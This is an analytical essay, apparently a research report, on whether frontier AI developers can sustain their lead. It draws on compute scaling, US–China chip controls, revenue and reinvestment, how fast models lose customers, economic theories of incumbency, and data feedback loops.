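Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that something like a ceiling applies to language models in general. Their argument concerns loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. Loss falls with effective compute *C* according to a power law:

$$L(C) = A\,C^{-\alpha} + L_0$$

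*L*₀ is the loss that would remain even with unlimited compute, because text is never fully predictable. Gundlach and colleagues use 0.155 for α, so ten times the compute removes about 30% of the loss above *L*₀.

If the follower has compute *C* and the leader has *RC*, the floor cancels out and the gap between them is

$$L(C) - L(RC) = A\,C^{-\alpha}\,(1 - R^{-\alpha})$$

If the ratio stays constant, so does the part in brackets, which is 0.30 for a ratio of 10. The part in front shrinks as the follower's compute grows. When *G* is 11.5, it shrinks by almost a third a year. After five years, the gap in loss is 15% of what it was, although the leader still has ten times the compute.

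Gundlach and colleagues apply this to a much more unequal race. Both developers start with $1,000 of compute, and then the leader raises its spending about 3.6-fold a year while the "meek" developer never spends more than $1,000. In their equation, the gap in loss peaks at about 0.20 after a little over three years, when the leader is spending 70 times as much. The gap then shrinks to 0.09 after ten years, when the leader is spending over 300,000 times as much. The timing of the peak depends heavily on α. With an older estimate of 0.057, the gap peaks about ten years after the start.

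Their data only partly support the argument. On a benchmark of exam questions, the best models costing $0.50 to $1 per million tokens (fragments of words) had moved closer to the best models at any price. But when they compared models by size, the gap seemed to stay constant or even grow, and they called the evidence inconclusive. They were also unsure whether the argument holds for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error instead of imitating human text. That is a serious limitation because developers now rely on reinforcement learning to teach models to reason.

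Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson also co-wrote the reply, *Two AI Metrics Diverged*. In it, Fogelson and colleagues accept the mathematics of loss but show that other measures of the same models behave differently. On any measure with an upper limit, such as a test score out of 100, the leader and follower eventually converge because both approach the limit. The paper calls these measures "meek" and contrasts them with "mighty" ones, on which the gap never disappears.

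A measure without an upper limit can also be meek, but only if it grows more slowly than log log *C*, which is extremely slow. When two developers' compute grows exponentially at different rates, the logarithms of their compute follow two straight lines that move apart. Taking the logarithm again leaves a constant difference, so under mild conditions, any measure that grows at least as fast as log log *C* preserves a gap.

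The length of the tasks a model can complete is a useful measure. If a task has many steps and fails when any one of them goes wrong, the number of steps a model can complete half the time is about 0.69 divided by its error rate per step. Fogelson and colleagues argue that error rates fall roughly in line with the loss above the floor, so a leader with ten times the compute makes about 70% as many errors as the follower. If the leader kept ten times the follower's compute, the follower's error rate would take about six years to fall from 1% to 0.1%.

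| Measure, with a constant tenfold compute ratio | Gap at the start | Gap six years later |
|---|---|---|
| Errors per 1,000 steps | 3 (10 against 7) | 0.3 (1 against 0.7) |
| Steps completed half the time | 30 (69 against 99) | 297 (693 against 990) |
| ECI points | 14 | 14 |
| Lag | 11 months | 11 months |

All four rows describe the same two developers. The lag is the same in each row because it depends only on when the leader had the follower's present effective compute, not on how anyone measures the results. In Gundlach's more unequal race, the lag grows. With the growth rates in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, a developer on a fixed budget moves along the leader's path at 55% of the leader's speed, so it falls more than five months further behind every year, even as the gap in loss disappears. The meek-models argument therefore shows that being behind may stop mattering for some purposes,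 but not that followers close the time lag.

Whether having the best model stops mattering depends on what customers want. Fogelson and colleagues compare two software engineers. One checks an AI agent's work every few hours and wants it to be correct. Once nearly all models succeed at tasks of that length, this engineer has little reason to pay for the best one. The other wants to hand over the longest task possible, and always gains from a better model. Chess already resembles the first case. Programs keep getting stronger, but a cheap phone can beat the world champion, so anyone who only wants to beat a human has no use for the strongest program.

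### Compute at the leading companies

Epoch AI measures compute in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that could perform the same number of basic operations per second. It has published estimates for five American developers at the end of 2025. The last column below is calculated from these estimates using the lag formula with a *G* of 11.5.

| Developer | Compute, millions of H100-equivalents | 90% range | OpenAI's compute as a multiple | Lag behind OpenAI from compute alone |
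|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | 1 | none |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | 1.1 | 2 weeks |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | 1.5 | 2 months |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | 1.8 | 3 months |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | 2.8 | 5 months |

Compute differences of this size among the top three give a lead of at most two months, so the timing of a release or a better method can easily outweigh them. Anthropic took the ECI record in June 2026 even though it had ended 2025 with about two thirds of OpenAI's compute.

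The figure for OpenAI is fairly reliable. The company disclosed that its computing capacity drew 0.2 gigawatts of power at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025, and a separate estimate based on its spending gives nearly the same number of chips. The figure for Anthropic is less reliable because Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) bases it mainly on a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts. Data centres that Amazon appears to have built for Anthropic held 500,000 to 700,000 H100-equivalents, which fits the estimate because Anthropic also rents other chips. But Anthropic spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2025, against OpenAI's $16.3 billion. It may have spent less because it added most of its capacity late in the year or paid less for its chips. If spending is the better guide, the ratio is 2.4 and the lag is just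 over four months.

OpenAI's lead over Anthropic in computing power has been shrinking. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had about 1.8 times as much as Anthropic at the end of 2024 and 1.5 times as much a year later. Since then, Anthropic's spending on compute has been growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, Epoch AI reported in November 2026. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, a rate of almost $40 billion a year, while OpenAI had committed to about $50 billion for 2026. If chips follow spending, Anthropic's lag behind OpenAI shrinks by about 1.4 months a year at these growth rates.

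OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their compute, which makes a lead in chips hard to defend against a rival that can raise the money. Anthropic and Google both rent compute from SpaceX, a competitor. Ownership is more concentrated, with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle holding 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI.

### The United States and China

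The gap between countries is much larger. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of the AI compute added worldwide since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including chips China makes itself. The United States has therefore added about seven times as much as China, which would put China almost ten months behind if both countries use their compute equally well. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* puts China's share at 15% and the rest of the world's at 10%, leaving 75% for the United States. With those figures, the United States has five times China's share, and the lag is eight months.

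Ratios between individual companies can be even larger. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. If those two companies used their compute no better than Anthropic did, this difference would put both more than 11 months behind it.

US export controls restrict the sale of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but smuggling has weakened them. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents (range 290,000 to 1.6 million) into China by the end of 2025. The central estimate is roughly a third of China's total, which implies that the country had about 2 million, not much more than OpenAI. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) found that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts had ended up in China. If the controls had kept out that third of China's compute, the ratio would be 50%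 larger and the lag about two months longer.

The controls also raise the price of compute for Chinese companies, by about 60% according to a tentative estimate from AI Futures Project. For a company with a fixed budget, that increase is equivalent to a little over two months of lag.

Chinese-made chips are unlikely to close the gap soon. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, to produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only 1% by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory chips. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* forecasts similar figures, 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027, even though it assumes Huawei will make far more chips than public estimates suggest.

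Huawei is mainly short of high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor. Chinese production of this memory is rising, and Epoch AI expects Nvidia's supply advantage to fall from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028. But over the same period, the computing power Nvidia gets from each gigabyte of memory should rise from nearly 3 times Huawei's to 9 times. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of memory in 2028, it would produce only about 11% as much computing power as Nvidia.

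In April 2026, Epoch AI guessed that the overall compute gap between the US and China had not changed much, and thought it unlikely to narrow much within two or three years. US policy has become stricter since then. Tao (2026) reported in *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* that the US Commerce Department issued a rule on 16 November aimed at Chinese companies that use advanced chips remotely through data centres in other countries. Kok, Yew and Ng (2026) reported in *Jensen Huang is back* that Tencent and Alibaba had warned of delays and possible cuts to their expansion plans. Experts quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China’s AI Labs* (2026) said the controls also give China more reason to develop its own chips quickly.

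The rule is too recent for its effect to show in compute figures. A one-time loss of access would lengthen the lag once, but if Chinese compute kept growing more slowly than American compute, the lag would lengthen every year.

According to Fogelson and colleagues, the effect of such controls depends on how a capability is useful. If it matters only up to a fixed threshold, such as being able to reproduce a known software attack, controls delay a country but don't stop it from reaching that threshold, provided its effective compute keeps growing. If more capability is always useful, a compute gap can preserve an advantage for as long as the gap lasts.

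## Revenue, capital and the incentive to reinvest

A lead in compute lasts only as long as someone keeps paying for it. AI developers pay for compute with revenue from customers and money from investors, lenders or a parent company's other businesses. Followers also reinvest their revenue, so reinvestment widens a lead only when the leader's compute grows by a larger percentage than theirs. Sytsma describes a pathway from income to hardware that has the same structure for whole economies.

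### When reinvestment widens a lead

Suppose a unit of compute costs $1. The leader earns $1.20 a year from each unit and the follower earns $1.00, and both spend half their revenue on more compute. The leader's compute grows by 60% a year and the follower's by 50%, so the ratio of the leader's compute to the follower's rises by about 7% a year (1.6 / 1.5 ≈ 1.07). If better algorithms also multiply both companies' effective compute by 2.8 each year, the follower's lag grows by about two weeks a year.

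The leader gains here because it earns more from each unit of compute. Size alone does not widen the lead. A company with ten times its rival's revenue and ten times its compute would grow at the same percentage rate, so the ratio would stay at ten.

Outside money adds to growth directly. If *R* is the leader's compute divided by the follower's, then

$$\frac{R_{\text{next year}}}{R_{\text{this year}}} = \frac{1 + s_L r_L + o_L}{1 + s_F r_F + o_F}$$

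where *s* is the share of revenue that a company reinvests, *r* is its revenue per unit of compute, and *o* is outside money as a fraction of the compute it already has. *L* and *F* stand for leader and follower.

| Case | Leader's growth | Follower's growth | Change in the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinvestment only | 60% | 50% | +7% |
| Follower gets outside money worth 10% of its compute | 60% | 60% | none |
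| Follower gets 20% | 60% | 70% | −6% |
| Both get 20% | 80% | 70% | +6% |
| Follower has no AI revenue and gets 60% | 60% | 60% | none |
| Leader pays 20% more for new compute | 50% | 50% | none |

A small follower needs little outside money to keep pace with the leader proportionally, but far more to catch up. Suppose the leader has 100 units of compute and the follower has 10, and in a year the leader buys 60 more units from revenue and the follower buys 5. The follower then needs outside money for 1 more unit to stay at a tenth of the leader's compute, and for 145 more to match the leader's 160.

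The example assumes that companies buy their compute and keep it. A company that rents pays for its whole stock again every year, so the stock follows revenue more closely. If both companies spend the same share of revenue on rent and have no outside money, the leader's 20% advantage in revenue per unit raises the ratio by 20% a year instead of 7%. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their compute, so they are closer to this case.

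With a constant 20% advantage, the lag grows by the same amount every year. It grows faster each year only if the advantage rises with the lead, for example because customers pay more for a model that is further ahead.

### Revenue and outside money in 2026

Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $11.6 billion in the second and $1.4 billion a year earlier (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). OpenAI took in about $10 billion, according to *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race* (Pejic, 2026).

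Epoch AI's figures for compute spending allow a rough estimate of what each company earns per dollar of compute. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute that quarter, and OpenAI had committed to about $50 billion for the year. If OpenAI spread that spending evenly over the year, it earned about 80 cents per dollar of compute, compared with $1.70 for Anthropic. Free users explain part of the difference. In 2025, OpenAI spent $8.0 billion on compute to serve users, including $3.5 billion for free users, according to data in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*. OpenAI had more compute at the end of 2025 but earns less from each unit, so at present the loop works against its lead in compute.

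Revenue alone would not pay for growth this fast. Anthropic's operating expenses were $17.5 billion, slightly more than its revenue, which left a loss of $567 million after a profit of $974 million in the second quarter. The expenses included $2 billion in non-cash charges for matching employees' donations. Excluding those charges and stock-based pay, Anthropic's profit was 15% of revenue, down from 19%. Nolan attributes most of that fall to compute bought under short-term contracts, which costs much more than compute under multi-year deals. Fast growth can therefore raise the price a leader pays for compute, which weakens the loop. Pejic puts OpenAI's operating loss at nearly $14 billion, 24 times Anthropic's, although the two companies' accounts are not fully comparable.

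Investors cover the difference. Anthropic's share offering in November 2026 was the largest stock market debut ever and raised $107 billion, including a private placement. That would pay for more than two and a half years of compute at the third quarter's rate of spending, and is about 40 times the company's adjusted profit for that quarter.

The offering valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion, so the company raised $107 billion by selling only about 7% of its shares. A rival worth $500 billion would have to sell 21% to raise the same amount. This creates a second loop, in which investors value a company more highly when its revenue grows fast, and the higher valuation makes capital cheaper. The loop can favour a leader even when no company in the industry makes much profit.

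Pejic concludes that access to capital has become a major moat, and that the offering has left Anthropic and Google as the only two serious contenders. Pejic thinks OpenAI would struggle to go public near the $1.25 trillion valuation it last aimed for, and that a low valuation would leave it short of cash. Pejic also assumes that money often translates "linearly" into model quality, which is too strong. If a tenfold increase in effective compute adds about 14 ECI points, doubling it adds only about four. OpenAI also shared the top ECI score with Anthropic as recently as October, but this is weak evidence about the future because a shortage of money would affect the models only after a delay.

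Anthropic has committed to spend $895.4 billion on computing and infrastructure, of which $70 billion falls due within 12 months, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). Before the offering, it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, more than twice what it owes in the first year. The whole commitment is about 13 times its annual revenue at the third quarter's rate, and revenue growth had slowed from 144% a quarter to 47%. Long contracts lower the price of compute, but Anthropic will still owe the money if its revenue stops growing.

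### Followers with other sources of money

Google, Meta and xAI can keep competing without earning much from AI. Google has its advertising and cloud businesses, and it designs its own AI chips. Meta can spend its advertising profits, and xAI belongs to SpaceX. In the example, a follower with no AI revenue keeps pace if its parent company increases the follower's compute by 60% each year.

Parent companies can afford sums this large. Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend about $325 billion on capital investment in 2025, and forecasts for 2026 exceed $500 billion. By comparison, OpenAI and Anthropic together earned $27 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or $108 billion at an annual rate. Not all of the capital investment supports followers, since much of it goes into data centres that these companies rent to AI developers. Still, a leader cannot rely on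 AI revenue alone to shut out rivals that have this much money.

But compute does not automatically bring in customers. Meta ended 2025 with about 84% as much compute as Anthropic, yet Pejic describes both Meta's Llama models and xAI's Grok as lacking influence in the market. Outside money can keep a follower's compute growing for years while its revenue stays small. How long this matters depends on whether customers stay with a model after they adopt it.

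### How quickly a model loses its customers

A trained model does not wear out, but it loses customers when better models appear. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* measures how fast this happens on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers buy access to models from almost every AI company. The authors reconstructed weekly sales from February 2024 to October 2026, largely from archived copies of the site. They calculated revenue by multiplying the tokens each model processed by its listed price. The data cover 358 model versions from 41 companies and include capability scores from the testing company Artificial Analysis.

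The main results cover 62 frontier versions, those in the top tenth for capability when they appeared. Each version's share of the marketplace's revenue is measured from four weeks after it appears, because buyers need time to adopt it. From that point, the version loses half its share in 12 weeks and three quarters in 20 weeks. After a year, about 4% of the share is left.

A version's sales can hold steady while its share falls. The marketplace's revenue grew about twelvefold over a typical version's first year, so a version still on sale at the end of that year earned about as much as before. If the marketplace had grown only as fast as OpenAI's and Anthropic's total revenue, that version's sales would have fallen by 67 to 78%.

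To find out where the lost share goes, the study separates a version's own decline from improvements in its competitors. It uses older versions with unchanged prices as a fixed reference. A fall in this group's combined share suggests that the alternatives have become more attractive, and the data show which products gained. Newer versions from rival companies took about four fifths of the loss, and the same company's newer versions took between a tenth and a third, depending on how closely a company's versions substitute for each other. Price cuts explained almost none of it. The finding about rivals is fairly robust but not precise. It rests on 28 versions still on sale after a year, and the rivals' share of the loss falls to about half if the reference group includes only versions at least a year old.

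Buyers on OpenRouter respond strongly to capability. An advantage of one standard deviation, about a year of progress at the frontier, multiplies a version's share by roughly 15. In the study's model, a product that stops improving loses share at the rate

$$\theta\,(1-s)\,g$$

where *θ* is buyers' sensitivity to capability (2.74), *g* is the yearly growth of frontier capability (1.03 standard deviations) and *s* is the product's own share. For a typical frontier version, this gives 2.78 log points a year. A log point is a change of one in the natural logarithm, so a loss of one log point leaves 37%. The measured loss to all other products was 2.56. A company with 27% of the market that stopped releasing models would lose about seven eighths of its share within a year.

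Companies hold their positions much longer than their models do. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet took more than 80% of the marketplace's revenue in early 2025. When Anthropic released a newer version that February, the older model's share fell by three quarters in four weeks. But Anthropic had the highest revenue of any company in 106 of the 116 weeks for which the study reports a leader.

The same paper also examines how long a company's lead in capability lasts. In 47 cases, a release moved a company well up relative to the average of the five leading developers. The gain shrank from 0.51 standard deviations at release to 0.33 after six months and 0.20 after a year. The paper's estimates of the rate of decline centre on 0.5 to 0.7 log points a year.

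| Asset | Loss of value in a year | Time to lose half |
|---|---|---|
| One frontier model version | 96% | 11 weeks |
| Capability carried into later versions | 39–50% | 12–17 months |
| Servers, by the lives companies use in their accounts | 24–28% | 2–2.5 years |
| Research in software and science, by official US rates | 16–22% | 3–4 years |

The capability figure is the least certain of these. One estimate is 0.74 log points, with a 90% interval from 0.17 to 1.42, while the fall from 0.51 to 0.20 would by itself imply 0.94. The extra revenue from a successful release did not measurably decline over the following year, but that estimate is also imprecise.

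A moat can therefore lie in whatever lets a company keep releasing good models, such as its methods, data, staff and compute, and in the customers who move from one version to the next, but it is unlikely to lie in any single model. Existing customers matter because a model has so little time to pay for itself. With a 60% margin, a version has to reach an annual sales rate of about three times its development cost within a month of launch. For a $1 billion training run, that is about $3 billion a year, which a company with no customers would find very hard to reach.

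The rapid losses also weaken the reinvestment loop. The study estimates that at least three quarters of spending on new versions replaces capability that rivals have made obsolete. A leader can therefore reinvest half its revenue and spend most of that money on maintaining its current position.

OpenRouter's data probably overstates how easily customers leave. Its buyers can switch models by changing one name in their code, and many of them choose it for that reason. The data excludes large companies with negotiated contracts, which probably switch more slowly. How quickly customers switch also depends on what they use the model for. A frontier version loses half its share of programming work in nine weeks, but takes about seven months to lose half its share of role-play, and shows no decline in translation. Programming is half of the marketplace's classified traffic and a major business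 for Anthropic. Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from customers who pay for the tokens they use, and a smaller part comes from subscriptions, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). Its customers pay much as OpenRouter's do, even if many of them have contracts that make leaving harder.

### Who has more reason to invest

A leader with more money may not choose to spend it on staying ahead. Economists have argued since the 1960s about whether an established company (the incumbent) or a challenger has more to gain from innovation. *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter* (Gilbert, 2006) surveys the debate, including a 1982 model by Gilbert and Newbery.

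In that model, an incumbent and a challenger compete for a patent, and whoever spends more is certain to win it. Suppose the incumbent earns 80 from its current product and would earn 100 if it alone had the new one. If the challenger gets the new product instead, the two compete, and the challenger earns 40 and the incumbent 30. Winning is worth 70 to the incumbent (100 instead of 30) and 40 to the challenger, so the incumbent outspends the challenger and remains a monopolist. The incumbent has more to gain because a monopoly earns more than two competitors combined.

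*Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly* (Reinganum, 1984) assumes that success is uncertain and reaches the opposite conclusion. Gilbert dates this result to 1983 and attributes it to the replacement effect: an incumbent's new product partly replaces profits it already has. If no challenger is about to succeed, the new product raises the incumbent's profit only from 80 to 100. A challenger starts with nothing, so all its profit is a gain. The result is clearest when the new product makes the old one worthless.

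| | Gain to the challenger | Gain to the incumbent if the challenger would otherwise succeed | Gain to the incumbent if nobody else would |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old product still competes | 40 | 70 | 20 |
| Old product becomes worthless | 100 | 100 | 20 |

When success is uncertain, the incumbent's gain lies between the last two columns. If the new product makes the old one worthless, the incumbent never has more reason to invest than the challenger. If the old product still competes, the incumbent has more reason to invest when the challenger would otherwise have more than a 40% chance of succeeding.

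In AI, that chance is close to 100%. OpenRouter adds a new version in the top tenth for capability about 11 times a year, and an established model faces a comparable rival release more than once every two weeks. A leader that doesn't replace its own model will soon lose that model's profits anyway, so the replacement effect gives it little reason to wait. The effect may be stronger for Google, because AI could displace its search advertising, which loses value much more slowly than a model.

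Both theories assume that the winner gets an exclusive right to the innovation, but an AI company usually gets a few months before rivals offer something similar. Gilbert notes that without exclusive rights, more competitors usually mean a smaller reward for each, which lowers everyone's incentive to invest. Etro argues in *Innovation by Leaders* that an incumbent has more incentive to invest than any outsider if anyone can enter the race and the incumbent can commit to its research spending in advance. Anthropic's long contracts for compute could serve as such a commitment, although their main purpose is to secure capacity.

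### When a lead encourages more investment

Economists call it increasing dominance when a leader tends to pull further ahead over repeated rounds of investment. Athey and Schmutzler (2001), in *Investment and market dominance*, worked out conditions that make a leader invest more than its followers:

- When one firm invests more, its rivals gain less from investing.
- A firm gains less from investing when its rivals are in a stronger position.
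- A firm gains more from investing when its own position is stronger.
- Investing does not cost the leader much more than it costs the followers.

The third condition holds in many markets because a better product increases both sales and the profit on each sale. An improvement that lets a company charge each customer $1 more is worth $2 million to a company with two million customers and $1 million to a company with one million. The same reasoning applies to AI training, whose cost does not depend on how many people use the model.

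The estimates from OpenRouter suggest that this force is strong in AI. In the study's model, three companies each have 27% of the market. If one moves ahead of the others by 0.3 standard deviations, about three and a half months of frontier progress, its share rises 19 percentage points to 46%, while falling behind by the same amount lowers its share 13 points to 14%. When companies could adjust their investment continuously, one that was 0.3 standard deviations behind invested almost nothing, while one equally far ahead kept up with the frontier. Near parity, however, this calculation never reached a stable answer, and in the study's game with separate monthly releases, the lead alternated. A lead may therefore need to reach a certain size before it discourages followers.

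Older models of patent races give a similar result. In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, a follower whose chance of winning is almost as good as the leader's still drops out unless it has some way to jump ahead. Followers in AI have often been able to jump ahead with a single release, which may be why companies some months behind keep investing heavily.

Budd, Harris and Vickers (1993), in *A Model of the Evolution of Duopoly*, found that competition between two firms tends to move towards the situation where their combined payoffs are highest. This often favours a wide gap, because a dominant firm and a weak one compete away less profit than two equals. But in some of their simulations the follower worked harder than the leader, even though every other force in the model favoured the leader. Athey and Schmutzler likewise found that a leader's advantage can disappear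 if firms plan far enough ahead or if the leader runs out of easy improvements. Gilbert describes simulations by Doraszelski in which a leader relies on the knowledge it has built up and cuts its spending, giving the follower a chance to catch up.

Followers may also choose different research from leaders. *Increasing Dominance With No Efficiency Effect* (Cabral, 2000) models two firms with equal research budgets that each choose between two methods. If both choose the same method, they succeed or fail together and the gap stays the same. Only a different result can close the gap, so the follower has a reason to try the less promising method. On average it falls further behind, but it sometimes catches up. The leader can respond by copying the follower's choice. AI companies copy each other's methods quickly. For example, after OpenAI introduced models that reason at length before answering,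 its competitors soon built their own.

In these theories, dominance increases only if improvements are worth more to the company with more customers and progress costs followers about as much as it costs the leader. The first condition probably holds in AI, but the second fails to the extent that followers can copy. The theories do not settle which AI companies will invest more.

### Price competition and the cost of training

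Reinvestment also requires customers to pay more than it costs to run the models. Narayanan and Kapur, in *Up the Stack*, expect competition to remove most of this margin. They start from the Bertrand paradox, a result in economics in which price competition between just two firms selling identical products eliminates their profit. If running a model costs $1 per million tokens and two companies charge $2, either can win every customer by charging $1.99. The other then charges $1.98, and the cuts continue until the price reaches $1.

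Narayanan and Kapur argue that AI models meet the conditions for this unusually well. Several companies offer similar models at similar cost, customers can compare them on public benchmarks, and software tools make switching easy. They also point to railways, airlines and telecommunications, where the companies that built the infrastructure captured little of the value it created. Airlines typically keep 2 to 4% of revenue as profit. If AI companies kept 5%, they would need $16 trillion to $32 trillion in annual revenue to recover an investment of $4 trillion to $8 trillion over five years. The upper revenue figure is about a quarter of the world's current economic output.

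The standard reply is that prices cannot stay at the cost of running models while companies still have to train new ones, because companies would never recover the fixed cost of training. This is why Vipra and Korinek saw the frontier as close to a natural monopoly, a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than several. Gilbert describes a more general version of the argument by the economist John Sutton, in which markets that cost more to enter support fewer firms because each firm needs enough profit to recover the cost of entry.

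Suppose customers spend $200 billion a year on frontier models, and each developer must spend $30 billion a year on research and training. As more firms enter, competition lowers the margin over running costs, which limits how many firms can cover that $30 billion.

| Number of developers | Margin over running costs | Gross profit per developer | After research and training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60% | $60 billion | +$30 billion |
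| 3 | 50% | $33 billion | +$3 billion |
| 4 | 30% | $15 billion | −$15 billion |

This market supports three developers, and it would still support three if customers' spending and the cost of staying at the frontier both doubled. A growing market therefore doesn't necessarily attract more competitors, as long as the leaders spend the extra revenue on more expensive models.

Evidence from 2026 fits this account better than a price war. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* puts the median gross margin at 73%. Its estimates imply that a 10% price cut raises a model version's share by 7% to 25%, whereas if products were identical, even a tiny cut would win the whole market. The range is rough because there was no clean experiment on prices, but it comes from OpenRouter, where price competition should be strongest. Although companies seldom cut the prices of existing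 models, the price of a given level of capability falls by about 71% a year, almost entirely because they release better or cheaper ones.

Prices are starting to matter more, however. Price reductions on new models and contractual discounts cost Anthropic about $600 million in revenue between the second and third quarters, equal to 3.5% of its third-quarter sales. High margins today also do not refute Narayanan and Kapur's prediction, which is about a later period, when training larger models no longer brings large improvements. Models would then become more alike and companies would have less reason to keep spending on training, so the fixed cost that now limits competition would shrink.

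Companies with other sources of income could bring that period forward. The limit of three developers in the example holds only if a fourth would leave rather than lose $15 billion a year. Google or Meta could absorb such a loss for years if it considered AI essential to its main business. If it stayed, margins would fall for every developer, including the leader, leaving less revenue to reinvest.

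Narayanan and Kapur see two ways for AI companies to escape low margins. One is to gain a near-monopoly, which they consider unlikely because they expect several companies to remain at the frontier. The other is to sell products and services built on the models, since customers would find these harder to replace than the models.

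## User data and the cost of switching

Products built on a model could protect a leader in two ways. They collect records of what people do with the model, which the company can use to improve it and perhaps widen its lead in capability. They can also make leaving inconvenient, which doesn't widen that lead but can keep customers from moving to a rival whose model is just as good.

### What the data loop needs

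A person who uses an AI model leaves a record of the task, of any corrections, and sometimes of whether the result worked. The company trains on some of these records, the model improves, and the better model attracts more use. This loop widens a lead only if the company has permission to train on the records and if extra records keep improving the model even when the company already has many. Rivals must also be unable to buy or generate similar data, and customers must respond to the improvement.

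Customers do seem to respond, judging by how strongly OpenRouter's buyers favour more capable models. Their sensitivity to capability determines how valuable usage data would have to be for the loop to compound. Suppose each company collects data in proportion to its use, and capability rises with the logarithm of the data. Then

$$\ln\frac{U_L}{U_F} = \theta k \,\ln\frac{D_L}{D_F}$$

where *U* is use, *D* is data, *θ* is buyers' sensitivity to capability (2.74), and *k* is the capability gained, in standard deviations, when data grows by one log point. *L* and *F* again stand for leader and follower.

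The loop compounds if *θk* is greater than 1. This requires a tenfold data advantage over the follower to be worth at least 0.84 standard deviations, or nearly ten months of frontier progress, which is almost as much as the 11 months a tenfold compute advantage provides. If customers were half as sensitive as OpenRouter's, the data advantage would have to be worth about 20 months.

Below the threshold, the loop enlarges a lead but doesn't make it grow indefinitely. If having ten times as much data were worth three months, a leader that would otherwise have twice the follower's usage would end up with about 2.7 times as much. In Sytsma's simulations, too, learning from deployment almost never produced a very large gap by itself.

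### Learning across users and learning about one user

*Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage* (Hagiu and Wright, 2020) models an established firm and an entrant that both use customer data to improve their products. Across-user learning uses data from some customers to improve the product for everyone, as when drivers' journeys improve Google Maps' traffic predictions. Within-user learning improves the product only for the customer who supplied the data, as when a thermostat adapts to one household's habits.

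Only across-user learning can widen a lead in capability. Within-user learning makes it harder for customers to leave the longer they stay, but it gives new customers no reason to choose the leader. Hagiu and Wright conclude in *Is knowledge power?* that a firm is best protected when it has both, because across-user learning attracts new customers and within-user learning keeps existing ones.

Even across-user learning does not guarantee that the firm with more data wins. In the model, a product's value to customers is a fixed amount plus an amount that grows as the firm learns, up to a limit. Suppose both products are worth 10 without any data. The established firm has learned all it can, so its product is worth 14. The entrant has no data but a better algorithm, so its product gains 2 in each period that it serves customers, until it is worth 16.

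| Period | Established firm's product | Entrant's product | Entrant's profit per customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 10 | −4 |
| 2 | 14 | 12 | −2 |
| 3 | 14 | 14 | 0 |
| 4 and after | 14 | 16 | +2 |

The established firm can cut its price to cost, so the entrant, whose product is worse, must at first sell below cost. If the entrant values next period's profit at 90% of this period's, its later profits are worth 14.6 today and its early losses 5.8, so it takes the market. At 70%, the profits are worth 2.3 and the losses 5.4, so the established firm keeps its customers. A data lead therefore protects best against rivals that cannot afford years of losses, and Google and Meta can afford them.

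A leader's data advantage also depends on how quickly the benefit of more data levels off. If a modest amount of data provides most of the benefit, a small rival soon gets nearly all of it. Hagiu and Wright give the example of smart thermostats, where Nest, the first producer, now has several strong competitors. More data stays useful for longer where rare cases are important. A driver-assistance system may reach 90% accuracy quickly, but the data that takes it from 99% to 99.99% can be worth far more because lives depend on it. AI agents may be similar, since a small fall in the error rate per step lets an agent complete much longer tasks.

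### What happens when companies train on usage

Tencent has run one of the most direct tests. In *Echo*, Dong, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained a code-completion model on the work of developers at Tencent Cloud. The model suggests code at the cursor, and the developer accepts it, edits it or types something else. Once the developer moves on, the system treats the code left there as what the model should have suggested. A larger model then trims this code to the piece the developer needed at that moment, and a checker discards faulty samples.

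Over five months, the share of suggestions that developers accepted rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. Users outside the group that supplied the data accepted 37.6% of the new model's suggestions, compared with 25.0% for a model trained on conventional data. This is across-user learning, because data from one group improved the suggestions for another.

But the team achieved this gain without enlarging the main training set, which stayed at 50,000 samples while the team improved its methods of extracting, checking and mixing them. The product had over 10,000 daily users, who made an average of 273 requests each a day, so 50,000 is less than 2% of one day's requests. Even if only one request in a hundred produced a usable sample, a rival with 200 equally active users could collect 50,000 samples in about three months.

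The acceptance rate may also exaggerate how much the code improved. In part, the model learned when to suggest nothing, and dropping bad suggestions raises the rate even if the remaining ones are no better. The share of all code that came from the AI rose much less, from 35.2% to 38.3%.

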